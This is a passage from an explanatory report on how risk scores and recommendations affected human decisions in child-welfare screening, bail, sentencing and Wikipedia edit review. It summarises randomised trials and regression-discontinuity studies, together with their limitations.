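Access to the score did not change the overall investigation rate. With or without it, teams investigated high-scoring families about as often as low-scoring ones. This may partly be because the caller's allegation often determines whether to investigate, and many high-scoring families already had an open case or had recently been investigated. Among children with the highest score, 30% had been through an investigation in the previous year, so another visit might have added little.

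To measure harm, Grimon and Mills used hospital records from the whole state, which neither the teams nor the tool's developers had. Starting 30 days after the report, they counted six kinds of visit:

- urgent or emergency admissions
- injuries
- emergency-room visits that better care could have prevented
- visits related to drugs or other substances
- diagnosed maltreatment
- deliberate injuries, including self-harm

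They converted each of the six counts to standard deviations from the control group's average, then averaged the results into a single harm index.

The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores were available (p = 0.046). If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large in about one trial in 22. By comparison, children the county placed in foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than the rest. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 0.17 per child to 0.13.

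If the score helped by improving the choice of investigations, the teams must have chosen differently among children with similar scores, and there is some evidence that they did. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate later came to 0.06 standard deviations less harm when the score was available, which suggests that the teams were passing over fewer children in danger. Investigators also found existing injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%.

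These two results support each other. If the group with scores had happened to contain healthier children, it would have had fewer later hospital visits whatever the teams did, but investigators should also have found fewer injuries in that group, and they found more. Adjusting for earlier hospital visits and other background facts barely changed the main estimate.

In a further check of children scoring 16 to 20, teams working without the score investigated children who had fewer relevant recent hospital visits than the children they did not investigate. When teams had the score, this perverse pattern disappeared, even though they never saw medical records.

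### Why a score might help people who don't follow it

Grimon and Mills think the score freed the teams' attention. Piecing together a family's history from scattered records takes effort, and the score summarises much of that history in a single number. The team can then spend more of the discussion on information the tool lacks, such as who now has custody or whether something at home has just changed. Teams may also have been asking whom a visit would help, which is different from asking who is at highest risk.

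The meeting notes offer some support for the researchers' idea of how the tool might work, though they chose the word lists to fit that idea. With the score available, the share of notes mentioning siblings or custody rose from 59% to 63% (p = 0.059), and the share containing words about time, such as "prior", "new" and "immediate", rose from 65% to 69% (p = 0.039). Some of the increase may also have occurred because the tool lists a score for every child in the family, which gives the note-taker a reason to mention siblings.

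A broader analysis sorted the language of the notes into 131 topics and used them to predict whether a team had seen a score. Its accuracy was about 0.55, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, which indicates that the conversations changed only slightly.

The benefits appeared almost entirely in complicated reports, meaning those where the notes recorded uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been to hospital for a reason associated with maltreatment. Help with the records should matter most in these reports, but a larger effect there would also fit other explanations, because these children came to more harm in the control group and so there was more harm to prevent.

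Seeing any number might have reminded teams to think about the family's past, in which case the score's accuracy would matter less. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that they can't rule this out. A trial could test it by comparing the score with a written reminder to review the family's history, but this trial had no such comparison group.

### How firm the results are

The main result is barely statistically significant at the 5% level, and the fall in injuries is not significant at that level (p = 0.068). The 90% confidence interval for injuries is a reduction of about 2% to 39%. All six kinds of hospital visit became less common, but no individual decrease is significant at the 5% level.

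Researchers often register their analysis before seeing the data, so they can't pick whichever version gives the best result. Grimon and Mills registered the hospital outcomes but not the method of combining them. Other reasonable methods all show a reduction, with p-values from 0.045 to 0.10.

The paper's most dramatic result is a 60% fall in the share of children in the worst 1% of the harm index, which amounts to about 20 children. The researchers did not register that analysis either. The trial found no clear effect on later hotline reports or on removals from home, though it was too small to detect even fairly large changes in removals.

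There were also mistakes in the random assignment. The organisation running the tool accidentally overwrote some assignments, so the researchers dropped 238 children. An attempted repair in March 2021 caused two new problems. Children with no mother listed in the records received individual assignments, and if siblings' assignments conflicted, the whole family went into the group with scores. Three such siblings therefore had a one-in-eight chance (½ × ½ × ½) of being in the control group, instead of one in two. The researchers corrected for this by accounting for the number of siblings.

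The repair also moved 80 children from the control group to the group with scores partway through the trial. Under the least favourable assumption about those children, the estimated reduction in harm shrinks to 0.04 standard deviations and is no longer significant (p = 0.10).

The evidence makes some benefit more likely than none, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Even a much smaller benefit could justify the expense. The tool cost about $280,000 over two years, and Grimon and Mills estimate that sparing 20 children from maltreatment would save public services about $1.25 million.

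The results on race are weaker. Among children with below-average scores in the control group, teams investigated Black children far more often than others, by 60 percentage points according to the paper's text and about 43 according to its regression table. The gap nearly disappeared when teams had the score, but the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison contained as few as 23. The registered version of the analysis, which uses the full 1–20 score instead of splitting children into two halves, shows no significant change, and neither does a version that adds information on race from hospital records.

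The score also appeared to narrow differences in harm between Black and other children, Hispanic and other children, girls and boys, and poorer and better-off families, but none of these changes is statistically significant. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills withdrew after tracing it to a problem with a command in their statistical software.

### Would mandatory investigations have done better?

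The score predicted harm, but the teams didn't follow it. To examine whether the county should make them do so, Grimon and Mills looked at children who scored 20 but whom the teams did not investigate. A rule like Allegheny's high-risk protocol would apply to these children first.

In the control group, where teams could not see the score, children who scored 20 but were not investigated had later harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. Mandatory investigation might have helped many of them. When teams could see the score, the figure was only 0.1 above average. These teams did not investigate more of the children who scored 20, but they apparently got better at telling which ones needed a visit, so a mandatory rule would have added visits mostly for children who didn't need them. The difference between the two groups is only marginally significant (p = 0.07), so it gives reason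 to doubt the value of a mandatory rule in that county but does not prove that the rule would fail.

Evidence from Allegheny suggests the opposite, because children just above its threshold for a default investigation had fewer injuries than those just below. But that comparison leaves out displaced cases, and it can't show how the same children would have fared if experienced teams had been free to consult the score or ignore it.

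Grimon and Mills also simulated basing the decision on the score alone, with the county investigating the 30% of children who scored highest. They couldn't observe what would have happened without an investigation to children whom the teams investigated but whose scores fell below that cutoff, so they assumed those children would have been no worse off. Although this assumption favors the score, using the score alone did no better than teams using the score, unless investigations were implausibly effective. The county would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families than the teams did.

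### Douglas County, where teams rarely changed their minds

An earlier trial in another Colorado county produced much less change. According to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019), staff there had been closing a large proportion of the reports with the highest scores and investigating a large proportion of those with the lowest. The scores were calculated afterwards from old records, but the mismatch suggested that a tool might make a large difference. The county introduced one in February 2019 as a year-long randomised trial, the developers report in the Centre's *Douglas County Decision Aid*.

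Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman evaluated a trial of the score. They found that the score reduced the time spent on each report by about 5% and somewhat changed investigation rates. They couldn't tell from the trial whether children were any safer. The pandemic disrupted it, and teams were assigned the score by the day, so a family reported twice could fall into both the group with the score and the group without it. This overlap makes it harder to compare what later happened to the children.

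*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts of 41 team meetings from the Douglas County trial. The meetings covered 207 reports, some with the score and some without. Teams paid attention to very high and very low scores and largely disregarded those in the middle. When a score differed from their own view, they said that the tool gave too much weight to the past and did not account for the present situation. They weren't hostile to the tool in principle, but the researchers found only two cases in which a team changed its decision because of a high score.

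The Douglas County transcripts make the Larimer result harder to explain, though the two are compatible. A score could draw a team's attention to custody or to a recent change at home, and so alter its decision, without anyone saying they had changed their mind. A transcript wouldn't necessarily show this. But the Larimer teams must have redirected a fair number of investigations to affect injuries across the whole group, and nothing in the Douglas County transcripts suggests that the score had that much influence.

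### Morning teams and afternoon teams

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where a technical limitation created something like an experiment. From December 2021, morning teams could see a risk score and afternoon teams could not. Each team had an hour to discuss up to four reports. The score again ran from 1 to 20, predicted removal within two years and left out the current allegation. Vaithianathan led the development of the tool in the Larimer trial and works at the centre that built it.

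Teams in this county could close a report, order a formal investigation or choose a less intrusive assessment, in which a caseworker still visits the family but doesn't have to make a formal finding of abuse or neglect. According to the abstract, making the score available had modest effects, which faded over time. Teams followed up on fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the families they did follow up on to the less intrusive assessment. The abstract reports no effect on higher-risk reports.

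One passage in the body of the paper attributes the overall effect to *increasing* investigation rates for low-risk and very-low-risk reports, but the abstract says the opposite. The regression results support the abstract. The table below sums the coefficients from the paper's most fully adjusted models, one based on whether the score was available and the other on whether the team was recorded as using it.

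| Risk category | Change in investigation rate when score available (points) | Change when team used score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 | −1.8 |
| Low | −4.0 | −9.1 |
| Medium | −2.2 | −8.6 |
| High | +4.8 | −4.2 |
| Very high | +1.6 | −1.7 |

The estimates for low-risk reports are all negative, though the −3.7 is not statistically significant. The two models give conflicting estimates for high-risk reports, so "no consistent effect" describes those results better than "no effect".

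The evidence for a shift to the less intrusive track is weaker. In a simple comparison after the score arrived, about 29% of the investigations ordered in the morning were formal, against about 46% of those ordered in the afternoon. But in the fully adjusted models, having the score made teams 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to choose the less intrusive track for low-risk reports. The simple difference may reflect the kinds of report each session received, since morning and afternoon teams saw similar average scores but a different mix of callers and allegations.

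A larger problem, which affects every estimate in the study, is that nobody knows how much the investigation rates of morning and afternoon teams differed before the score arrived. The county's timestamps were too unreliable to show which earlier reports had gone to which session. After the score arrived, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, a gap of 11 points. The score would appear to have reduced morning investigations by 4 points if the earlier gap was 15 points, but to have increased them by 6 if it was 5.

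The abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, but according to the paper's limitations section, that design was impossible because the labels it needs were missing. The regressions adjust for the supervisor, the date and the type of report, which helps but can't replace the comparison that design would have provided. They also use far less data than the abstract implies. Of the roughly 130,000 observations the county supplied, each representing one child on one report, the main models of investigation decisions use either 6,845 or about 22,800.

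The study provides little evidence about whether children were safer. In one table, using the score was associated with fewer repeat reports within two years, but another shows repeat reports rising from 51% to 56%. Teams chose when to use the score, so neither result isolates its effect.

Haim and Vaithianathan also tested whether the display acted as a recommendation. The tool coloured each score from green to red, and they used a regression discontinuity at each colour change. Most changes made no difference, but teams became more likely to investigate and to choose the formal track when the colour changed from orange to red. A red score may therefore act as a weak default, even though there was no official default.

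### When the effect fades

In the morning-and-afternoon county, the score's influence weakened even as teams recorded using it more often. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that teams may have learned from the score and begun applying those lessons without looking at it, or may have kept opening the tool out of habit but paid less attention to it. The predictions may also have become less accurate as reporting patterns changed after the pandemic. In the first case, afternoon decisions should have improved too, and the shrinking gap between morning and afternoon decisions would be a sign of success. The missing session labels make that difficult to check, and the paper's tables don't break the effect down by month.

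The Larimer trial gives only a hint that the benefit faded. The reduction in harm was similar for the first three quarters of the children to enter the trial and absent for the last quarter. But the researchers had the least time to follow that last group, and all families became eligible for scores when the trial ended, so the trial may have missed an effect in that group.

Haim and Vaithianathan argue that an optional score may gradually lose its influence, but that giving it enough weight to prevent this means it starts to determine the decision. They suggest that agencies consider requiring teams to investigate high-risk reports unless they give a reason not to. They base this partly on the finding that the score predicted removals better than the teams' decisions did. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the teams were deciding whether an allegation met the legal standard for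 an investigation, and the score did not take the allegation into account.

An optional score can also shift decisions in line with its predictions. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records and used it to help decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened. The Larimer teams were deciding whether to send anyone at all, often based on a single phone call, which may partly explain why they gave the allegation so much more weight than the score.

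## Defendants in Kentucky and Virginia courts

Judges in Kentucky and Virginia receive a risk score and a recommendation, and they can override the recommendation more easily than a hotline screener in Allegheny County can. Kentucky also lets court staff release some defendants with low or moderate scores before a judge sees their cases, so the score helps remove human review for those defendants. Virginia uses the score at sentencing, where every defendant faces a judge, so the score can only influence the judge's decision.

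### Kentucky's twelve questions

After an arrest in Kentucky, a judge sets the terms on which the defendant may leave jail before trial. The judge can require money bail or allow release without it. Bail is meant to bring defendants back to court and protect the public, so the decision is largely a prediction of what the defendant will do if released. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Fayette County in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. He couldn't pay the $7,500 bail the judge set, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

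Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976. From March 2011 to the middle of 2013 it used a checklist worth up to 24 points.

| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| Faces a new charge while another case is pending | 7 |
| Has a conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| Has no verified local address, or has lived in the area for less than a year | 2 |
| Has an active warrant for missing court, or missed court before in a felony or misdemeanour case | 2 |
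| Has misdemeanour convictions | 2 |
| Has a history of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| Has no verified means of support | 1 |
| Faces a charge in one of the three most serious felony classes | 1 |
| Missed court before over a criminal traffic violation | 1 |
| Has felony convictions | 1 |
| Has convictions for violent crime | 1 |
| Is on probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk and 14 or more high risk. A pending case carries the most weight. A defendant with no pending case and no conviction for escape could reach 14 only by having all ten of the other factors, so it is unsurprising that about 90% of cases were rated low or moderate.

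An officer of the courts' pretrial service interviewed the defendant, added up the points and telephoned a judge within 24 hours of booking. The officer told the judge the defendant's risk level but not the point total, and the judge usually decided within a few minutes.

### The 2011 law

Kentucky's jails and prisons filled up during the 2000s, and the legislature responded with House Bill 463, which took effect in June 2011. Judges could already hear a defendant's risk level, but the law required them to consider it. It also made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

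The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, says a court "shall" release a defendant who poses a low risk of flight, is likely to appear for trial and is unlikely to endanger others, but the judge decides whether the defendant meets those conditions. To override the default, a judge only had to give the officer on the telephone a reason, and "flight risk" was enough.

The legislature asked for a large change. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that judges had been allowing release without money bail in 32% of cases, while the new default covered 90%. A default that matched existing practice would have covered only scores below 4, instead of all scores below 14. Either threshold could be used with the points scale, and the choice between them was political.

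Judges mostly made decisions as they had before the law. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who left jail before trial rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%, when full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. Within a couple of years the rate had fallen below its level before the law, a more complete reversal than in child protection, where the effects faded. The median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of these defendants, though some judges granted it to more than 70% and others to almost nobody.

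Stevenson's separate 2018 article on the law found that even this small increase came with more missed court dates and more crime before trial.

The law changed bail decisions more than it changed releases. Albright estimates that it raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges spared money bail by 15 percentage points, from 31%. Both results can be true because many defendants pay bail. If 63% left jail when judges had spared about 31% from money bail, roughly half of those released must have paid. Not having to pay helps these defendants and their families, but it doesn't change whether they are released.

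### Why a recommendation moved judges who already had the score

Most courts and agencies introduce a score and a recommendation together, so researchers can't tell which one changed the decisions. Kentucky introduced the score first and added the recommendation through a 2011 law. If a recommendation only conveys a prediction, the law should have had no effect on judges who already knew the risk level.

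Albright tests this at the line between 13 points (moderate) and 14 points (high). After the law, judges spared defendants money bail 12.7 percentage points more often just below the line than just above it. But the risk label also changes at that line, and people above it more often have felony convictions. These differences already produced a gap of 6.5 percentage points before the law, when there was no recommendation. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation.

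That figure may be slightly too high, because some judges hadn't asked for the risk level until the law required it. The recommendation is the same on both sides of the line between low and moderate risk, so the jump there reflects the level alone. It was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, a ratio that suggests judges had already been hearing the level in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20%, Albright puts the effect of the recommendation itself at 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40% on a starting rate of 16%. The estimates for the period before the law rest on less than three months of data, so the range is probably less certain than it looks.

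A simpler check supports the same conclusion. People arrested for a misdemeanour who score zero are obviously low-risk, so the label "low risk" gives a judge no new information about them. Before the law, judges set no money bail for 66% of them, and the law still raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes what a mistake costs the judge. In a simplified form of the model, a judge sets money bail when

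p × c > q × k

where p is the probability that the defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released without bail, c is the blame the judge would take for that, q is the probability that money bail will keep the defendant in jail, and k is the cost to the judge of jailing someone. Say p is 20%, q is 50%, c is 10 and k is 3. The left side is 2 and the right side is 1.5, so the judge sets bail. Now the legislature recommends release, and the judge can point to the legislature if something goes wrong. If that cuts c to 6, the left side drops to 1.2 and the judge lets the defendant go, although the predicted risk hasn't moved.

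Kentucky elects its judges. Voters may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but nobody can identify a jailed defendant who would have behaved well if released. This makes the explanation plausible, but the data don't establish it, because a judge who simply thinks legislators are entitled to set bail policy would have responded in the same way.

Recommendations can also increase detention. Albright cites David Hausman's 2024 study of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the American agency that detains migrants. The agency's release rate halved after its scoring tool stopped recommending release. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so the change in recommendations may not account for the whole fall.

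### Black and white defendants with the same score

In Kentucky, a common default created a racial gap among low- and moderate-risk defendants that had hardly existed before, even though a common default ought to make courts more alike. The evidence is in an earlier version of the same paper, Albright (2024); the 2025 version doesn't cover race in its main text.

Before the law, judges spared Black and white defendants in this group money bail at similar rates. The law raised that rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. The pattern also holds among defendants with the same score, so it isn't a result of Black defendants having higher scores on average.

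They do have somewhat more, 6.4 against 5.3. If judges had always followed the recommendation and had set money bail for everyone else, that difference alone would have produced a gap of 3.3 points across all defendants. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

Individual judges applying the recommendation more favorably to white defendants than to Black defendants appears to explain at most a small part of the racial difference. When Albright allows each judge to respond to the law differently, three-quarters of the difference disappears and the rest is no longer statistically significant. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30% are. Judges in the counties with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, regardless of the defendant's race. If the Black share of a judge's defendants was 10 points higher, the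 judge's response was about 4 points weaker.

It is unclear why judges in counties with more Black defendants took less notice of the recommendations. These counties may be larger and have more closely fought elections, or their judges may have had worse experiences with people they released. Albright also suggests that a recommendation may protect judges less from political criticism in racially mixed places. The cause makes little practical difference to a Black defendant in Louisville, for example, because a white defendant with the same score was more likely to have been arrested in a county where the judge followed the default.

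In Allegheny County, by contrast, where overriding the high-risk default requires a supervisor's approval, the default seems to have narrowed the racial gap. When judges can override a default by saying two words on the telephone, it can do little to make judges with different habits decide cases the same way.

### Release without a judge

Kentucky's courts later took some of these decisions away from judges. Under a programme called administrative release, pretrial staff can free a defendant without a bail hearing. Individual judges could opt in from November 2015, and the programme became mandatory across the state in January 2017. Since January 2024 it has been called the Pre-Arraignment Release Protocol.

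By then Kentucky had replaced its checklist. It now uses the Public Safety Assessment, a score that many American courts share, which adds up points for nine facts about a defendant. A low or moderate score isn't enough for release. Christopher, Rowe and Sturtevant (2024), in *Pretrial Release Outcomes FY 2023-2024 Statewide*, list the other conditions that applied under the original programme, though the courts changed the details several times. Staff could not release anyone who

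- faced a charge that the courts class as a public-safety concern
- was in jail for contempt of court, a probation violation, bail jumping or breaking a protection order
- had previously missed court or broken a condition of pretrial release.

In practice, most people who qualify face minor charges. *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (Darcy, 2026) describes the current protocol as covering nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanours, partly to save resources for higher-risk defendants. If a defendant fails any condition, staff must call a judge within 24 hours of booking. The judge then gets the police citation, criminal history, risk scores and a recommendation.

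Staff can release a defendant without a judge, but they can't use the score to keep one in jail. The defendant therefore loses nothing when a judge doesn't review the case. If the release is a mistake, anyone it harms is outside the case, such as the victim of a later crime that a judge might have foreseen.

Christopher and colleagues counted how cases left pretrial custody in the two years to June 2024. In the district courts, which handle most of the minor charges, 42,739 of 235,852 cases (18%) ended in administrative release. Defendants were released without money bail in another 23% of cases and on money bail in 26%, and they stayed in jail until the case was over in 24%. In the circuit courts, which try felonies, only 53 of nearly 69,000 cases ended in administrative release.

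The pandemic provided a rough test of expanding administrative release. In April 2020 Kentucky's Supreme Court ordered it for many more people, including those charged with the lowest class of felony, if the charge was neither violent nor sexual and the defendant wasn't at high risk of committing a new crime. Staff could already release many of these people but hadn't been doing so. *New Data Helps Pave the Way for Bail Reform in Kentucky* (Spalding, 2021) uses court data to compare mid-April through November 2020 with the same period in 2019.

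| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative releases | 15,281 | 31,336 |
| Rearrested after administrative release | 8% | 11% |
| Releases by a judge | 82,633 | 50,738 |
| Rearrested after release by a judge | 8% | 10% |

The share of releases made without a judge rose from about 16% to 38%, and rearrests rose by similar amounts among people released with and without a judge. Spalding, who writes for a policy group that campaigns for bail reform, concludes that releasing more people did not compromise public safety.

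The figures are encouraging but limited as evidence, because the two tracks hold different people. Administrative release is meant for safer defendants, so their rearrest rate might be expected to be lower than that of defendants released by judges, but it was not lower in either year. Expanding administrative release also moved some of the safer defendants out of the judges' pool, which would have raised the rearrest rate in that pool even if no one's behavior had changed. 2020 was also an unusual year for both crime and policing.

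Selective labels are a milder problem here than with most gates, because Kentucky's courts learn whether a released defendant returns for trial and whether police arrest them again. The courts could use those records to compare similar defendants before and after January 2017, when the programme became mandatory. That comparison would reveal more about the effect of losing the judge's review than the pandemic does.

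### Virginia's score for nonviolent offenders

Virginia toughened its sentences in the 1990s and began requiring people convicted of felonies to serve at least 85% of their terms. The legislature worried that prisons would overflow, so it asked the state's sentencing commission for a score to identify the 25% of nonviolent offenders least likely to reoffend, so that courts could keep them out of jail or prison. Courts piloted the score in the late 1990s and adopted it statewide in 2002.

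The score applies to people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. If the score is below a threshold, the guidelines also recommend an alternative, known as diversion. This can be probation, a community sanction or, for someone who would otherwise go to prison, a shorter term in a local jail. The judge can ignore the recommendation.

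In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the score, with no detectable increase in public safety or decrease in imprisonment. Their working paper of the same title (2019) gives the detailed figures, which may differ slightly from the published ones.

A regression discontinuity analysis compared defendants close to the threshold on either side. Those who just qualified for a recommendation of diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation itself therefore changed some judges' decisions, but courts diverted fewer than half of the defendants whom the guidelines recommended for diversion.

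Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who were eligible for scoring with defendants who weren't, before and after Virginia adopted the score. Despite the jump at the threshold, they found that the overall effect on imprisonment and sentence length was close to zero, and the estimate was precise. Judges had become more lenient towards people with low scores and harsher towards people with high ones, and the two changes cancelled out. In the raw figures from Stevenson and Doleac's 2018 report, the share of eligible defendants whom judges diverted went from 34% to 33%.

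Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this change in who was incarcerated reduced crime, although crime should have fallen if the same number of cells held people who were more likely to reoffend. Judges also appeared to use the score less over the years.

The researchers considered several explanations. One was that prison makes high-risk people more likely to reoffend after release, which would offset the crimes it prevents while they are inside. The evidence went against this, since incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. Another was that the score predicts poorly. The researchers tried to build a better one, but even under ideal conditions its predictions accounted for less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. Both scores could still sort many defendants into higher and lower risk, though judges may already have known most of the information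 they provided. The best-supported explanation was that judges were declining to follow the score for young defendants, who made up a large group.

Virginia also has a score for sex offenders, with the opposite purpose. A high score raises the upper limit of the recommended sentence, while a low score leaves the recommendation unchanged. People just above the threshold received sentences 34% longer than people just below it. The commission had wanted longer sentences for sex offenders, but their sentences became shorter overall after the state introduced the score. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges who wanted to be lenient but feared bad publicity if the person offended again. Albright's account of Kentucky is similar.

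### Lesser blame for the young

Age is one of the strongest predictors of crime, and Virginia's nonviolent score is higher for younger defendants. Courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because they see young people as less to blame. A 20-year-old convicted of theft may therefore have both a high score and a good claim to mercy.

Relative to older defendants, those under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated after Virginia adopted the score, and their sentences became 12% longer. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation, and found relative increases of 15 points and 53%. By overriding recommendations, judges prevented about three-quarters of each increase. According to the 2024 article, strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

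The overrides were errors if the only purpose of a sentence is to prevent crime, because judges were freeing people who were more likely than others to offend again. But a sentence is also supposed to reflect blame, which the score does not estimate. The leniency was systematic and went to a group that courts had long treated that way, so it looks more like a policy than a series of misjudgements.

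This affects studies that compare judges with algorithms. In one well-known simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that letting an algorithm decide who waits for trial in jail could cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. Such estimates count every departure from the risk ranking as a mistake. If judges depart from it partly because they don't want to jail teenagers, they will keep doing so when given a score, and the real gains will be smaller. The argument for leniency toward young defendants is a little weaker for bail than for sentencing. A defendant awaiting trial hasn't been convicted, so blame shouldn't be a factor, although a few weeks in jail may do more damage at 18 than at 40.

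Other overrides in Virginia are harder to defend. The strictest judges diverted about 20% of their low-risk offenders, while the most lenient diverted almost 70%. Judges' views about youth can explain much of that range only if those views differ widely. Some judges may have had no programmes to send people to, which Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* calls the treatment-resource hypothesis. But Stevenson and Doleac point out that diversion was also rare in many of the most populous counties, where programmes should be easier to find.

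Black defendants had substantially higher scores than others, but adopting the score had no detectable effect on racial disparities across the state, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for Black defendants. Disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the score. This was partly because of the scores themselves and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient towards a white defendant with a high score than towards a Black defendant with the same score, a difference that no accepted aim of sentencing supports. According to the simulation, strict adherence to the score might also have widened racial disparities slightly.

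A score can also change which facts make judges more lenient. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan gave judges a written, invented case whose defendant was either relatively poor or relatively affluent. Adding a risk assessment made the judges less likely to imprison the affluent defendant and more likely to imprison the poor one. Perhaps judges who are weighing blame see a hard life as a partial excuse, but a risk assessment leads them to see it as a sign that the defendant will reoffend. Judges may decide differently in real hearings.

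### How often overrides beat the algorithm

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang measured how often judges' overrides beat an algorithm in bail decisions. The comparison is difficult because nobody knows how defendants kept in jail would have behaved if released, a problem called selective labels.

The courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the behavior of people released by lenient judges to infer something about how strict judges' detainees would have behaved if released. From this, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release while each judge's release rate stayed the same. Holding the rate constant matters because a judge could otherwise look accurate just by jailing more people.

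About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than they would have by overriding at random. The remaining 10%, who beat the algorithm, seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked, and they reacted less to dramatic events. Albright notes that Angelova and colleagues found that judges became harsher after police arrested another local defendant for a violent crime, although that arrest had no bearing on the case before them.

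The result reflects poorly on judges, but their overrides were assessed by misconduct before trial. By that measure, a judge who released a young defendant out of concern for what jail would do to him would have made a poor override. The measure is closer to the legal standard for bail than to the one for sentencing, so this objection alone isn't enough to dismiss the finding. The finding also doesn't mean that courts should forbid overrides. If courts could identify the 10% of judges in advance, they might do better to let those judges override freely and ask the others for stronger reasons, though nobody has shown that this would work.

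### The Dane County trial

Kosuke Imai and colleagues used a more direct method, a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. They studied the Public Safety Assessment, the score Kentucky now uses. Staff calculated it for arrested people, but the judge received the score and its recommendation in only a randomly chosen half of the cases.

Random assignment gets around the problem of unseen outcomes. If each group has 1,000 defendants, about the same number in each, say 200, would commit a crime if released without cash bail, even though nobody can identify them all. If 100 of them are released and offend in the group with scores, and 120 in the group without, the score has helped the judge avoid 20 releases that would have turned out badly. If 700 of the other 800 are released without cash bail with the score and 720 without it, the score has also led to 20 more needless bail orders, so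 the judge's total number of mistakes is unchanged.

In the first analysis, based on early data, providing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. A later analysis by Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues, published in 2025, found that providing the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions about cash bail. Decisions based on the score alone were worse than the judge's, whether or not the judge had seen the score, and so were those of a large language model of the time. According to an earlier draft, the score recommended needless cash bail more often for non-white defendants than for white ones.

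That seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues, whose algorithm beat nine in ten judges, but the studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared how well judges and the algorithm would choose if both released the same share of defendants. The Dane County researchers evaluated the tool's actual recommendations, including how often it called for cash bail. A tool can rank defendants well and still recommend bail too often, just as Kentucky's legislature could have set a threshold of 4 or 14 on the same checklist. The trial also covered only one county, and a judge there may have been better than most.

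## Wikipedia edits just above and below the flagging threshold

On Wikipedia, each case is an edit, a saved change to an article that almost anyone can make, and the reviewers are volunteers. Their usual sanction is to undo the edit, which another volunteer can restore just as easily. The stakes are much lower than in a bail hearing, but the records are far better because Wikipedia keeps a public history of edits and of who undid them. Millions of those edits have risk scores close to a flagging threshold, and researchers have used them to measure how flagging affects what happens to an edit when the underlying risk hardly changes.

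### How volunteers check new edits

*ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2020) reports that English Wikipedia receives about 142,000 edits a day. Edits appear on the site immediately, and volunteers called patrollers check them afterwards. Many patrollers work from a page called Recent Changes, which lists the latest edits with the article's title and the editor's name. Others follow a watchlist of articles they care about. A patroller who thinks an edit damages the article can revert it, which restores the earlier version. Damage includes vandalism, such as hate speech, gibberish or jokes, and honest mistakes by beginners.

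Wikipedia received about 290,000 edits a day across all languages. Halfaker and Geiger calculate that checking them all at ten a minute would take 483 hours a day. A reasonably good model can exclude 90% of the edits from review and still keep almost all the blatant vandalism in the remaining 10%. That cuts the work to about 48 hours a day, which would take 24 volunteers working two hours each instead of 240.

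Patrollers also get help from bots, which automatically revert the crudest vandalism on some editions, and from a program called Huggle, which shows users the edits most likely to be damaging first.

### From a score to a coloured flag

ORES, the Objective Revision Evaluation Service, was a scoring system run by the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that operates Wikipedia's servers. Its "damaging" model gave each edit a risk score from 0 to 1, usually within a second or two. The developers trained the model on edits that volunteers had labelled as damaging or not, and on edits by established editors, which the developers assumed were not damaging. The labelling screen hid signs of who had made each edit.

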